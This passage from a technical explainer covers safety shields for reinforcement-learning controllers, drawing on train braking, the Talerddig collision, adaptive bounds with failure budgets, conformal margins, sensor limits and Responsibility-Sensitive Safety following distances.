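where Q is the critic's estimate. This looks more informative, because the program now knows exactly what the shield does. But the middle factor is zero wherever proposals are aliased. For the train, â is the lower of a and −0.245, so it does not change at all when a changes above that limit. The whole product is then zero, however good the critic is. With the shield in the environment, the signal vanishes completely only if the critic is perfect. A real critic is a smooth approximation that may still slope in a useful direction.

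Markgraf and colleagues proved that the best achievable total reward is the same under both treatments. They also proved that the two treatments produce identical updates at every step for some algorithms with random policies, such as A2C, whose critic estimates the value of states rather than actions. The choice therefore matters mainly for algorithms such as TD3, whose policy always gives the same action in the same state.

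The remedy depends on whether the shield is treated as part of the environment or part of the policy. If it is part of the environment, the usual remedy is a penalty of w(a − â)², where the weight w determines how much overrides count. If the projection is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward cannot fix the zero factor, so the program has to push the proposal directly. It can add the squared distance to the training objective, but this considers only the present step and moves the proposal no further than the edge of the permitted set. Markgraf and colleagues' remedy is to train a second critic to estimate all future penalties, which can also move the proposal into the interior.

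The experiments used a pendulum, a drone, a point robot that had to get past three obstacles, and a building with a battery and a heat pump. Each version was trained seven times, and every trained agent was tested with ten random seeds. The experiments also tried four values of w between 0.1 and 2. The table shows the average total reward for TD3, where values closer to zero are again better.

| Task | In environment | With best penalty | In policy | With best remedy |
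|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
| Drone | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
| Robot with obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

Building the projection into the policy without a remedy was clearly worse than the other treatment on three of the four tasks, and some training runs never converged. Adding a remedy made it match or beat the other treatment, but training took 3 to 12 times as long. The results with remedies are somewhat inflated because they show the best of several settings. Results also varied a lot between runs.

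These results qualify the earlier advice to add a penalty. On the pendulum task, the TD3 agent hardly ever triggered the shield even without a penalty, and adding one with weight 2 worsened its total reward from −11.5 to −45.5. For A2C on the obstacle task, the same weight worsened the reward from −19.5 to −56.1 and raised the number of overrides from 57 to 100 per episode. In that task an obstacle always stands between the robot and its goal, so the best safe actions usually lie on the edge of the permitted set. A penalty that works well for balancing a drone can therefore make performance much worse on a navigation task.

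### Fewer emergency stops near people

Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, had found the same problem with a fixed penalty for each emergency stop. In a simulated navigation task, a penalty of 0.01 did not change the number of stops. A penalty of 0.1 made the agent put avoiding stops above everything else, and its task reward collapsed.

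They looked for a method that needs no such tuning, mainly for robots that work near people. Emergency stops keep people safe, but they are abrupt and the robot loses time recovering from them. In their system, each of the agent's actions lasts several shield cycles. In every cycle, the shield checks that the robot could continue the movement for one more cycle and then stop. A movement can therefore pass the first few checks and fail a later one, for instance because a person might have come too close by then.

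Before each movement begins, the addition checks the whole movement and the stop that would follow it. If this check fails, *proactive replacement* tries random actions until one passes. *Proactive projection* looks for a target close to the intended one that the robot can reach with no possible collision. If neither finds an acceptable action, the robot takes a neutral one, such as not moving. The original shield still checks every cycle, so safety does not depend on the addition.

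In the main test, a simulated arm with six joints had to reach a target position while a person made pre-recorded movements nearby. With the ordinary shield, the agent triggered an emergency stop in as many as 7.5 per cent of its steps early in training and 2.5 per cent once trained. Adding either proactive replacement or proactive projection cut the trained agent's rate to about 0.25 per cent. Replacement did not reduce the reward, and projection reduced it slightly. A third method, which automatically adjusts the penalty to keep the number of stops below a limit, did not find a policy that both performed well and stopped less often.

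The two additions ranked in the opposite order in the navigation tasks. Projection again greatly reduced the number of stops, but replacement helped less because its random draws often contained no acceptable action. Thumm and colleagues also ran the agents on a real robot arm and reported smoother movements and fewer stops, but gave no counts.

The tenfold reduction counts only emergency stops, not the times when the addition itself changed the agent's action. It shows that the arm moved more smoothly, but not that the agent had learned to keep away from people. Later results from Markgraf and colleagues suggest that making the penalty proportional to the correction does not remove the need for tuning either.

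### When a shield need not cost performance

Aliasing and badly chosen penalties can hinder learning, but they leave open whether a shield also limits what an agent could achieve with unlimited training. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that it need not. Their theorem requires a *perfect* filter. Such a filter always sends a safe action, and it never changes an action that is already safe. "Safe" here means that the action keeps the machine within the viability kernel, where some controller could still keep it safe. The theorem also assumes that:

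- every training episode starts in the viability kernel
- the environment and the rewards follow the same rules throughout, and the rewards are bounded
- the filter does not change over time

Under these assumptions, the machine stays safe throughout training, whatever the agent proposes. Any algorithm guaranteed to converge in ordinary problems of this kind also converges with the filter, provided its other conditions, such as enough exploration, still hold. If the trained agent comes within ε of the best total reward possible with the filter, the agent and filter together come within ε of the best total reward any safe policy could earn.

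The last part follows from comparing the available choices. Write F(s, a) for the action that the filter sends when the agent proposes a in state s. If the agent tries every possible proposal, F produces every safe action, because it leaves safe actions unchanged. It produces nothing else. For any estimate Q of the total reward that follows an action, therefore,

max over all proposals a of Q(s, F(s, a)) = max over all safe actions â of Q(s, â).

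The left side describes an agent that learns behind the filter with no information about safety, while the right side describes an ideal agent that is given the exact set of safe actions and picks the best one. The equality holds in every state, so the best total reward satisfies the same equations for both agents. These equations have only one solution, so the best total reward is the same for both.

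The theorem holds however the filter chooses its substitute. Replacement and projection therefore have the same best final result, even though an agent that always proposes to accelerate needs 23 seconds to stop the train with replacement and 20.75 with projection. A fully trained agent behind a replacing shield would propose the gentle braking itself. The theorem concerns the limit of training and gives no rate at which an agent approaches it. There is also generally no proof that the large networks used in practice converge, so aliasing can still leave a real agent stuck far from the optimum.

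A filter that relies only on full braking can be perfect for the train, but often isn't for a car, which can also swerve. At 30 m/s, such a filter makes the car slow down 60 metres before the stationary van, although a swerve from 50 metres would be safe. Because the filter blocks safe actions, the theorem no longer applies. The agent never experiences a lane change at full speed from 50 metres, and however long it trains, it can do no better than the best policy that uses only actions the shield permits.

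A pessimistic model, such as one that assumes the steepest slope everywhere on the line, has the same effect. Assuming that the filter stays the same also excludes some designs, such as Rabiee and Safari's, whose backup controller improves while the agent learns.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated two-wheeled robot car. In one task it had to reach a goal among four pillars, and in the other it had to drive quickly around a circle without crossing the surrounding walls. One filter simulated a trained backup controller for up to 100 steps and accepted an action only if the car came almost to rest within those steps. This filter allowed no violations in five training runs per task. On the first task, agents trained with it matched the final reward of agents trained without a filter. On the second, they earned a higher final reward and learned faster. Another filter, which needed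 less computation because it relied on a network's estimate of safety, allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred in unfiltered training.

Both filters relied on trained approximations, so neither was perfect in the sense of the theorem. The experiment therefore shows that an imperfect filter can be good enough, but it does not test the theorem. The successful filter also required the car to come to a stop, which suggests that this kind of backup may have little effect on performance in some tasks.

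### Taking the shield away

The theorem covers the agent only together with the filter it trained with, so the agent's own proposals need not be safe. With a projecting shield, an agent that always proposes to accelerate drives the train about as fast as is safely possible, so it can gain almost no further reward by learning. If someone removed the shield 215 metres before the stopping point, the train would pass that point 9.6 seconds later at 24.8 m/s, still accelerating.

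All four of these studies tested their shielded agents with the shield still on, so they provide only indirect evidence about removing it, through how often the shield still had to intervene. In Markgraf and colleagues' drone task, the shield overrode the TD3 agent trained without a penalty 194 times in an episode of about 200 steps, which means the shield chose almost every action. The strongest penalty reduced this to 46 overrides and also improved the reward, but 46 unsafe proposals per flight would still be far too many without a shield.

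In the building task, a penalty with weight 1 reduced TD3's overrides from 17 per episode to none, but its total reward fell from −16.1 to −23.1. For A2C, the penalty reduced overrides from 17 to 2 and slightly raised the reward. A count of zero is still weak evidence of safety, because it comes from only about 70 episodes (seven trained agents with ten test seeds each). An override could still be necessary in up to about 4 per cent of episodes.

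The count also covers only states that the shield allowed the agent to reach. Without the shield, a single bad action can take the machine into states that never occurred in training, where the agent has had no chance to learn how to recover. Agents that train without a shield do visit such states. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, the unfiltered agents learned to avoid collisions by experiencing them. They violated the safety limits less often as training went on, because each violation ended the episode and they lost all later reward. A shielded agent never has that experience, and a penalty teaches it only where the shield intervenes.

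## When the brakes are weaker than the model says

The shield protects a train only if the brakes are as strong as it assumes. The stopping-distance proof assumes that full braking always slows the train at a rate of at least B. Suppose B is 1 m/s² and the train is running at 20 m/s with exactly 200 metres left. The shield commands full braking, just as the proof says it will, but wet leaves on the rails limit the real deceleration to 0.7 m/s², so the train needs about 286 metres to stop. It passes the stopping point at 11 m/s and comes to rest about 86 metres beyond it.

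The proof relies on full braking leaving the margin unchanged, which is false when the brakes are weaker than modelled. If the real deceleration is b instead of the modelled B, the calculated braking distance shrinks by only b/B metres for each metre travelled. With b = 0.7 and B = 1, the train loses 0.3 metres of margin per metre, or 86 metres over the whole stop. The shield can measure this loss in every cycle, but it can't command harder braking.

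Engineers can assume weaker brakes, measure the brakes in service, or do both. The safety claims they can then make differ in strength. The strongest is that safety is *certain* as long as the brakes stay within a stated bound. A weaker claim is *probabilistic*, with a proved limit on the chance of failure. The weakest is *measured*, meaning that some share of tests ended safely.

### The collision at Talerddig

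On the evening of 21 October 2024, a passenger train in central Wales approached a passing loop at Talerddig, where it had to wait for a train coming the other way. The line uses the European Train Control System, which brakes a train automatically if it is going too fast to obey a speed limit or stop in time. The UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch reconstructed the events in *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig, Powys* (2026).

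The system commanded full braking at 91 km/h, about 640 metres before the stopping point. The train would have stopped in about 360 metres at the 0.88 m/s² that this type achieves with good grip. In the loop it achieved only 0.29 to 0.39 m/s². It passed the stopping point at 54 km/h, ran out onto the single line and hit the other train 1,080 metres further on. One passenger died and four people suffered serious injuries. RAIB's chief inspector, Andrew Hall, called it the first fatal collision between trains in more than 25 years.

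The brakes had no defect. A train can brake only as hard as its wheels grip the rails, and with a friction coefficient µ its deceleration on level track cannot exceed about 9.81µ m/s². RAIB's simulations put µ at about 0.06 before the stopping point, which allows at most 0.59 m/s², while full braking needs a µ of about 0.09. British railway guidance describes values from 0.05 to 0.09 as typical of damp autumn mornings, so the train could not reach the assumed deceleration in ordinary weather without putting sand on the rails.

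The train had two sanding systems, and neither delivered any sand. The automatic one probably had an electrical fault. Staff had tested it the day before, but the test button used a circuit that bypassed both faulty parts that RAIB later found. The driver did not think to use the emergency sander. According to RAIB's simulations, a working automatic sander would have prevented the collision. The train's approach speed also contributed, because it made hard braking necessary.

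Beyond the loop, the line descends at 1 in 56, and µ fell to about 0.035. Gravity on that slope adds about 0.175 m/s², which the brakes could at most cancel. The stopping distance for a descending train is v²/2(B − m), so the denominator is then zero and no length of track is enough to stop the train.

Network Rail, which owns the track, had assumed normal grip when it specified the system's braking calculations. It explained in its 2010 braking document that allowing for every level of grip would make the system too conservative, and it left drivers to adapt when grip is very low. If a learned agent replaced the driver, safety in those conditions would again depend on the agent, which the shield is meant to check.

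Confidence in the automatic braking also led the project to reduce other protection. The usual safety distance beyond a stopping point was 180 metres, but the project obtained permission for a shorter one on the grounds that the system would supervise every train continuously. At Talerddig the distance was 81 metres. A seven-page risk assessment covered the whole route. It gave a maximum rate of two violations of speed or distance limits per billion train-hours, but left out the slope and the single line beyond the Talerddig loop.

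### The price of a worst-case value

The simplest remedy is to set B so low that the real brakes are always stronger. The proof leaves braking strength as a symbol, so it needs no change, and safety is certain as long as the bound holds.

A shield that assumes weak brakes makes trains brake early even when the rails are dry. A train that is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s² needs 200 metres to stop. If the shield assumes 0.7 m/s², the train has to start braking 286 metres before the stopping point and loses about 4 seconds per stop. If the shield assumes 0.3 m/s², roughly what the train in the loop at Talerddig achieved, braking has to start 667 metres away and the stop takes about 23 seconds longer. Trains also have to run further apart.

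Assuming a lower B adds more stopping distance at higher speeds. At 130 km/h, the top speed on the approach to Talerddig, a train needs about 740 metres to stop at 0.88 m/s² and 2.2 kilometres at 0.3 m/s². Even 0.3 would have overstated the braking available on the descent beyond the loop. For a railway exposed to such conditions, no positive value of B is both certain to hold and useful, so the designers have to treat the rails, restrict speeds at risky times and places, or accept some chance of failure.

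### Safety as a percentage of stops

US freight railways accept some chance that a train will stop too late, and they try to measure it. Their positive train control systems predict each train's stopping distance and apply the air brakes if the crew has not braked in time. *Development of an Operationally Efficient PTC Braking Enforcement Algorithm for Freight Trains* (Brosseau, Moore Ede and colleagues, 2013) describes an attempt, made for the Federal Railroad Administration, to make these predictions less cautious.

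The weight of the cars, the strength of their brakes and many other quantities are uncertain, so the possible stopping points form a distribution around the predicted one. The algorithm therefore aims short of the real target by a distance called the *target offset*. If the stopping points followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 metres, an offset of 129 metres would make 99.5 per cent of stops end before the target, and 99.9995 per cent would require 221 metres. Halving the standard deviation would halve both offsets, so better information about the brakes would let the train stop closer to the target without reducing safety.

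The researchers estimated the distribution by Monte Carlo simulation. They simulated each combination of train, speed and slope many times, drawing the uncertain quantities at random from distributions that represent their real variation. They used hundreds of thousands of simulated stops to derive a formula that sets the offset according to the train's make-up, its speed and the slope. They checked the simulations against a smaller number of tests with real trains.

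Adaptive functions reduce the uncertainty by measuring the train itself. One measures how long a change in air pressure takes to travel along the brake pipe, and another measures how effectively the brakes slow the train. An emergency-brake backup monitors the stop and applies the emergency brake if the ordinary brake application is proving too weak. The ordinary offset can then be smaller because it no longer has to cover the worst trains on its own.

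The project also tested an algorithm from the supplier Wabtec that incorporated some of these ideas. In the table, a stop counts as too short if a train braking from below 30 miles per hour halts more than 500 feet before the target, or if a train braking from a higher speed halts more than 1,200 feet before it.

| Algorithm in simulation | Stopped before the target | Stopped too short |
|---|---|---|
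| Researchers' final version | 98.91% | 8.24% |
| Wabtec, with calculated brake force | 99.03% | 32.31% |
| Wabtec, with assumed brake force | 99.66% | 40.27% |

The original algorithm stopped too short 75.06 per cent of the time. The researchers' version nearly eliminated this problem, but it overran in about 11 of every 1,000 enforced stops. Their objective was to avoid overrunning in 99.5 per cent of stops, which allows 5 overruns in every 1,000, and only the most cautious version in the table met it. Wabtec was still developing its algorithm at the time.

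That objective is far looser than the 99.9995 per cent that Mitsch and colleagues cite. Brosseau and colleagues justified it with a fault tree, which combines the probabilities of all the failures needed for an accident. Automatic braking matters only when the crew has failed to brake. If crews failed at one stop in 10,000, for example, and the system overran in one of every 200 such cases, only one stop in two million would end in an overrun.

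This argument does not hold for a learned agent that relies on its shield. An agent that always accelerates until the shield intervenes would overrun one stop in 200. Such reliance is a realistic possibility, since the shield in Markgraf and colleagues' drone task overrode one trained agent in almost every step. Interpreting a shield's failure rate therefore also requires knowing how often the agent triggers the shield.

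An average over many conditions can also hide the bad ones. If a stretch of track is slippery one morning, every train that brakes there faces the same danger, and successful stops elsewhere do not reduce it. The safety percentages were measured in simulation, so they depend on how well the chosen distributions represent such mornings.

Lauby (2014), in the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Technical Bulletin PTC-14-03*, states that there will always be some probability, though very small, that a train fails to stop before its target. The bulletin lets railways replace field tests with a validated simulation, but requires full field testing again if the simulation differs from observed results by more than 15 per cent, or if a train passes its target at any speed during a field test.

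### Noticing that the model is wrong

The ModelPlex check that compares a train's motion with its model can reveal weak brakes while the train is running. Suppose the model assumes that full braking slows the train by 1 m/s². If the train brakes fully from 20 m/s and is still moving at 19.3 m/s after one second, instead of 19, its deceleration is only 0.7 m/s². While the observed motion fitted the model, Fulton and Platzer's 2018 method restricted the learning agent to actions proved safe. Once the motion no longer fitted, the agent could try other actions to get back to conditions the model covered.

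In 2019 they extended the idea to several candidate models. The agent may take only actions that are safe under every candidate that still fits the observations. For example, a train might start with candidate braking rates of 1, 0.85 and 0.7 m/s², and it must allow for 0.7 until a brake test rules that value out. Safety is guaranteed if one of the candidates is correct and is never eliminated by mistake.

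Testing the brakes helps only if the train still has room to stop. A train at 20 m/s that can brake at only 0.7 m/s² needs about 286 metres, so it can stop if it first brakes hard with 300 metres left, but not with 200.

The system at Talerddig reacted to the mismatch by commanding the emergency brake after about six seconds of full braking had failed to slow the train enough. But on this type of train, the emergency brake provides no more force than full service braking, and grip limited the braking in any case. For the same reasons, the emergency-brake backup of Brosseau and colleagues would not have helped. Sand could have helped. RAIB estimated that if the emergency sander had started at that moment, the train would have stopped just beyond its stopping point, but only the driver could start it, by striking a plunger in the cab. A monitor for weak brakes is most useful if it can automatically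 trigger a remedy that doesn't depend on the same brakes and grip.

### Bounds that tighten with experience

Feng and colleagues replace the list of candidate models with ranges of possible values. In one of their examples, the agent commands an acceleration u and the train's real acceleration is θu + φ. The number θ describes how strongly the train responds to commands, and φ is a constant disturbance. Both are unknown, so the shield keeps a lower bound θ₋ and an upper bound θ₊ on the response, and an upper bound φ₊ on the disturbance. Full braking is the command −B. It is guaranteed to slow the train by at least θ₋B − φ₊, which must be positive, and the invariant becomes

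x + v²/2(θ₋B − φ₊) ≤ e.

Suppose B is 1 m/s², θ lies between 0.7 and 1.1, and φ is zero. At 20 m/s, the shield has to reserve 286 metres for braking. If measurements later show that θ is at least 0.9, it can reduce this to 222 metres.

Learning may only tighten the bounds. A tighter bound raises the guaranteed deceleration, so any train state that satisfied the invariant before an update still satisfies it afterwards.

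The shield also has to calculate the highest acceleration that a command u could produce. When the agent accelerates, this comes from a strong response, θ₊u + φ₊. When it brakes, u is negative, so the highest acceleration comes from a weak response, θ₋u + φ₊. The check that Feng and colleagues published uses θ₊ for every command, so it can overestimate the braking.

For example, a train travelling at 20 m/s has 290 metres left, and the agent proposes to brake at 0.5 m/s² for one second. Using θ₊ = 1.1, the printed check calculates that the train needs 289.9 metres and allows the action. If θ is really 0.7, the train needs 295.6 metres and will overrun by more than 5 metres. A check that uses θ₋ for negative commands rejects the action but still permits full braking whenever the invariant holds. The problem doesn't affect the paper's train experiments, because those agents could choose only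 between full braking and full acceleration.

### A budget for being wrong

The shield improves its bounds using noisy measurements of acceleration. As a simpler case, suppose a train measures its deceleration under full braking. The sensor's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s², and the shield accepts a one-in-a-million chance of setting the bound too high. A single reading of 0.9 m/s² then supports a guaranteed deceleration of only about 0.42 m/s². An average of 0.9 m/s² supports about 0.80 m/s² if it comes from 25 readings, and 0.85 m/s² if it comes from 100. The allowance for noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of readings. Averaging does not remove an error that affects all the readings equally.

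Every new bound based on measurements has some chance of being false, and these chances add up. The shield therefore starts with a *failure budget*, such as one in a million for the whole run, and subtracts the accepted chance of error at each update. This budget allows ten updates at one in ten million each. Once it is used up, the bounds no longer change, and the train can continue indefinitely. The theorem guarantees probabilistic safety, meaning that a run is safe with a probability of at least one minus the budget, provided that the train starts safely and the model and the description of the sensor noise are correct. If the agent receives a new budget for every training episode, the overall chance of failure can grow with the number of episodes.

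The agent may decide when to use the budget and which measurements to combine, but it must decide before seeing their values. Otherwise it could take 100 readings and keep only the most favourable, which would make a false bound roughly 100 times as likely as stated. Feng and colleagues compare this to *p*-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report the one that gives the result they want. The shield also bars the agent from reusing a measurement in a later cycle. By then, the train's motion may depend on the measurement's value, so choosing it again could amount to choosing it by value.

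An agent can learn to use the budget well within these rules. In one set of simulations, a train had to reach a station quickly on tracks with unknown slopes. Combining a few readings at a time worked best with an accurate sensor and irregular track, while larger batches were better with a noisy sensor and smoother track. In both cases, the learned strategy was at least competitive with the best fixed one.

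The researchers compared three agents on each task: one without a shield, one with an adaptive shield, and one with the same shield but without the ability to learn bounds. The table shows each agent's average reward after training (higher is better) and the unshielded agent's average number of crashes during training.

| Simulated task | Reward, no shield | Reward, adaptive | Reward, non-adaptive | Crashes, no shield |
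|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one fixed hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 110.7 |
| Train, irregular track, accurate sensor | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 102.7 |
| Train, smoother track, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94.3 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 325.7 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987.0 |

Neither kind of shielded agent crashed during or after training. The unshielded agents still crashed after training in every setting except the train on irregular track. In that setting, the non-adaptive shield reduced the reward by 4.2 points, and adaptation recovered 3.3 of those points. Shielding added at most 15 per cent to the training time.

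The absence of crashes confirms that the shields worked as designed when the simulated slope and sensor noise were of the kind they assumed. It is only weak evidence about real trains, where conditions may differ. The comparison of rewards is more informative because it shows how much a fixed worst-case bound can reduce performance.

### Brakes that change along the line

Bounds that only tighten are suitable for a quantity that stays the same, but grip can change within a few hundred metres. The train that crashed at Talerddig had slowed normally at its earlier station stops that evening. A shield that treated those stops as evidence about a constant θ would have tightened its bounds just before the grip failed.

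Gentle braking would not have revealed the problem either. On the approach to the loop, the driver had twice used the lowest brake setting, which normally slows the train at about 0.29 m/s². The rails had enough grip for this, and the driver noticed no wheel slide until full braking began. The formula θu + φ assumes that doubling the command doubles the response. But when grip is poor, the train responds normally up to a limit and barely responds to any further increase, so finding the limit requires braking hard enough to reach it.

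For quantities that vary with position, Feng and colleagues use a bound that weakens with distance from the measurement. Their example is a slope whose effect on acceleration can change by at most k for each metre of track. If the measurement was taken 50 metres away, the shield adds an allowance of 50k to the measured value. The shield can always fall back on a fixed worst-case bound, so it never does worse than if it had learned nothing.

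The same method could in principle handle grip, but the allowance would have to be large. In RAIB's simulation of the accident, µ fell from 0.06 to 0.035 within about 100 metres of track, which removes about 0.25 m/s² of possible deceleration. If such a drop could occur anywhere, a measurement of 0.9 m/s² would guarantee only about 0.4 m/s² after another 200 metres. A train needs roughly that distance to stop from 20 m/s on good rails, so what the shield had learned would be of little use. A map of slippery places on the route, or a report from the train in front, might help more than the train's own brake history.

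### Learned models and calibrated margins

Feng and colleagues' method needs an expert to write a formula with a few unknown numbers. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) instead uses a Gaussian process to learn the machine's motion from data. This statistical model gives each prediction a range of uncertainty, which is wide where there is little data. The shield works like model predictive shielding, except that it accepts an action if the predicted path very probably stays safe and reaches a lasting safe state.

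The failure budget here covers a whole run. If the total chance of failure over 1,000 cycles is limited to one in a hundred, each check may be wrong with a probability of one in 100,000. For the guarantee to hold indefinitely, the permitted chance of error per check has to keep shrinking so that the sum stays finite, which makes the shield stricter as the run goes on. Goodall reports no safety violations on a set of control tasks.

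The guarantee still requires engineers to supply a backup controller and a region in which it is already known to keep the machine safe despite every permitted disturbance. The machine must start inside that region, its motion must be smooth enough for the statistical model, and the model's estimates of uncertainty must be sound. A sudden change in a train's grip on the rails would violate the smoothness assumption, and the model could not predict it from past data.

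*Conformal calibration* makes weaker assumptions about the shape of the errors. In *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) apply it to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance behind the one in front. They recorded 500 steps of driving, measured the error between each predicted next state and the real one, and used the 451st smallest error as the safety margin. If a new step comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, there is at least a 90 per cent chance that its error is no larger than this margin.

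That probability applies to a single step, and a test episode had 500 steps. If each step independently had a 10 per cent chance of a larger error, practically every episode would contain one. A larger error does not necessarily break the safety requirement, but the theorem no longer rules out a violation. Even for one step, the theorem guarantees the requirement with the stated probability only if the margin is at least about 1.8 times the calibrated error. In the main comparison, the filter with a fixed calibrated margin set it equal to the calibrated error, and the filter that updated its margin started from the same value. The shares of safe episodes are therefore experimental measurements that the theorem does not guarantee.

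In that comparison, learned and conventional controllers drove simulated cars carrying different loads on different slopes, and the cars also differed in how strongly they responded to throttle and brakes. Each filter supervised 2,400 episodes, and none allowed a collision. An episode counted as safe if the car always kept a gap of 3 metres plus the distance it travelled in 1.5 seconds.

| Filter | Safe episodes |
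|---|---|
| One assumed model, no calibrated margin | 74.4% |
| Eight models, fixed calibrated margin | 88.9% |
| Selected models, margin updated while driving | 94.3% |
| Eight models, larger fixed margin | 95.3% |
| Barrier rule applied to all eight models | 99.0% |

Updating the margin clearly improved on the filter with a single model, but the worst-case filter in the last row was safer still and changed the controllers' commands by about the same amount on average. Its main drawback was computing time. In a separate test on matched hardware, the updating filter took 21 per cent less time per step than the worst-case filter, but had 161 safe episodes out of 180, compared with 170 for the worst-case filter. Zhou and colleagues conclude that their evidence does not show that updating the margin while driving is better in general.

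However, these tests favoured the worst-case filter, because the car's true mass, slope and response strength always matched one of the eight models on its list.

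## Where the hazard is and how others will move

Strong brakes do not help if the shield uses the wrong stopping point. On a signalled railway, the trackside computer sends the train its stopping point. A car or robot has to work out its own from cameras, radar or laser scanners, and the point may move. Its stopping guarantee therefore needs two more premises. The shield must locate the machine and the nearest hazard to within a stated error, and other vehicles and people must not move in worse ways than the shield allows for.

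### Sensor range, position error and hidden areas

Suppose a car's sensors detect obstacles up to R metres ahead. Something could be standing just beyond that distance, so the car must always be able to stop within R. If it takes τ seconds to detect an obstacle and start braking, and then slows at b, the condition is

vτ + v²/2b ≤ R.

The highest speed that satisfies this is √(b²τ² + 2bR) − bτ. With R = 50 metres, τ = 0.5 seconds and b = 6 m/s², it comes to about 21.7 m/s, or 78 km/h. On a wet road where b is only 3 m/s², the limit falls to 15.9 m/s. Doubling the sensor range to 100 metres raises the dry-road limit only to 31.8 m/s.

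The condition assumes that the obstacle stands still. An object approaching at speed w covers w(τ + v/b) metres before the car has stopped. For a person running towards the car at 2 m/s, the limit falls from 21.7 to 19.8 m/s. For an oncoming car at 20 m/s that never brakes, it falls to 8.8 m/s. A shield on an ordinary two-way road therefore has to assume that oncoming cars stay in their lane, or it will hold its own car to about 32 km/h.

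The shield also needs a rule for the space beyond its sensors. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) assumes that when the simulated car detects nothing within 50 metres ahead, there is another car 50 metres away, driving at the top speed of 10 m/s. This does no harm in the simulation, because a car at top speed can stop in about 10 metres. At 30 m/s the same brakes would need 75 metres, so the shield would have to assume a stationary obstacle at the edge of its range.

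Measurement errors reduce the margin too. If the train's measured position could be wrong by p metres and its measured speed by q metres per second, the shield has to assume that the train is further along and faster than it appears. The margin becomes

e − (x + p) − (v + q)²/2B.

With 225 metres left at 20 m/s and a braking deceleration of B = 1 m/s², a position error of 2 metres and a speed error of 0.5 m/s reduce the margin from 25 metres to about 12.9. Most of the loss comes from the speed error, which adds 10.1 metres to the braking distance. These allowances do not accumulate from cycle to cycle. If an action passes the check with the allowances included, the true margin will not be negative at the end of the cycle. A less favourable measurement may then mean that no action passes the next check, but full braking is still safe.

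*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* applies this correction to positions that a neural network extracts from images. The researchers trained the network by pasting one picture of each relevant object onto a background in many positions and orientations. The agent learned from the whole image, while the shield used only the extracted positions and subtracted the largest possible error from each distance. The agents never entered an unsafe state in four simple simulated tasks, including following another car. The theorem requires the network to locate every relevant object to within the stated error, so allowing for position error does not help if the network misses an object altogether.

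Some hazards are within range but hidden. Suppose a car is about to pass a parked van, and a person could step out from behind it at speed w. If the van's edge is s metres to the side of the car's path, the person reaches the path after s/w seconds. The car does not run into the person if it can stop before the crossing point, or if its front has already passed that point when the person gets there. At some distances from the van neither is true, unless

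v ≤ 2b(s/w − τ).

With w = 2 m/s and the same brakes and reaction time as before, a gap of 3 metres allows 12 m/s and a gap of 2 metres allows 6 m/s. With a gap of 1 metre, no speed is low enough. Drivers routinely pass parked vans with a metre to spare, so they evidently rely on people not walking out without looking. Designers have to build such an assumption explicitly into the shield, or the car will never get past the van.

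### The safe distance behind a moving car

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, propose a set of these assumptions for road traffic. They work at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and call their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. It expresses mathematically the legal duty of care, the obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others. Five rules summarise it: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid any accident you can without causing another.

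The first rule requires a minimum gap. In the worst case it covers, the leading car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind accelerates throughout its response time τ before it starts to brake. If the follower has speed v, maximum acceleration a and braking b, and the leader has speed u and maximum braking c, the safe distance is

d = vτ + aτ²/2 + (v + aτ)²/2b − u²/2c,

or zero if this is negative. The first three terms are the train's stopping check, with the response time in place of the control cycle. The last term is the leader's braking distance, because the leader's rear end keeps moving forward until it stops.

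Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s and the follower takes 0.5 seconds to respond, during which it could accelerate at 2 m/s². The follower then brakes at 4 m/s², and the leader brakes at up to 8 m/s². The follower covers 10.25 metres before it brakes and needs another 55.1 metres to stop from 21 m/s. The leader stops in 25 metres, so the safe distance is about 40.4 metres. The two-second rule gives a similar distance at that speed, 40 metres, but at 30 m/s the formula gives about 79 metres, or 2.6 seconds.

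The proof checks the gap only at the start and when both cars are at rest, because the gap is smallest at one of those two moments. The leader brakes harder, so once the follower is the faster car, it stays faster until both have stopped. This argument fails if the follower brakes harder than the leader. With b = 8 and c = 4 m/s² in the example, the formula gives a safe distance of zero, but the follower would come about 1.9 metres closer before its stronger brakes took effect. Yan and colleagues use a separate formula for this case.

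The rule does not restrict a car while its gap is larger than the safe distance. Once the gap becomes too small, the car may accelerate at no more than a during its response time. It must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again, and if it stops, it must not set off while the gap is too small. The safety proof is by induction over these episodes. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a computer-checked proof in KeYmaera X that the rule prevents collisions along the direction of travel and that the distance is optimal.

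When several cars are nearby, the shield calculates an acceleration limit for each one and applies the lowest. This works because the rules never require a car to speed up. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that if a car also had to accelerate when another approached fast from behind, it could face contradictory demands, as in the earlier example of a car braking between two others.

### What the rule promises

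A car that follows the model does not cause a collision, but other cars may still hit it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car surrounded by others on a motorway, which has no room to escape if a neighbour swerves into it. A car could rule out such situations only by never driving. If every road user follows the model and its assumptions hold, there are no collisions.

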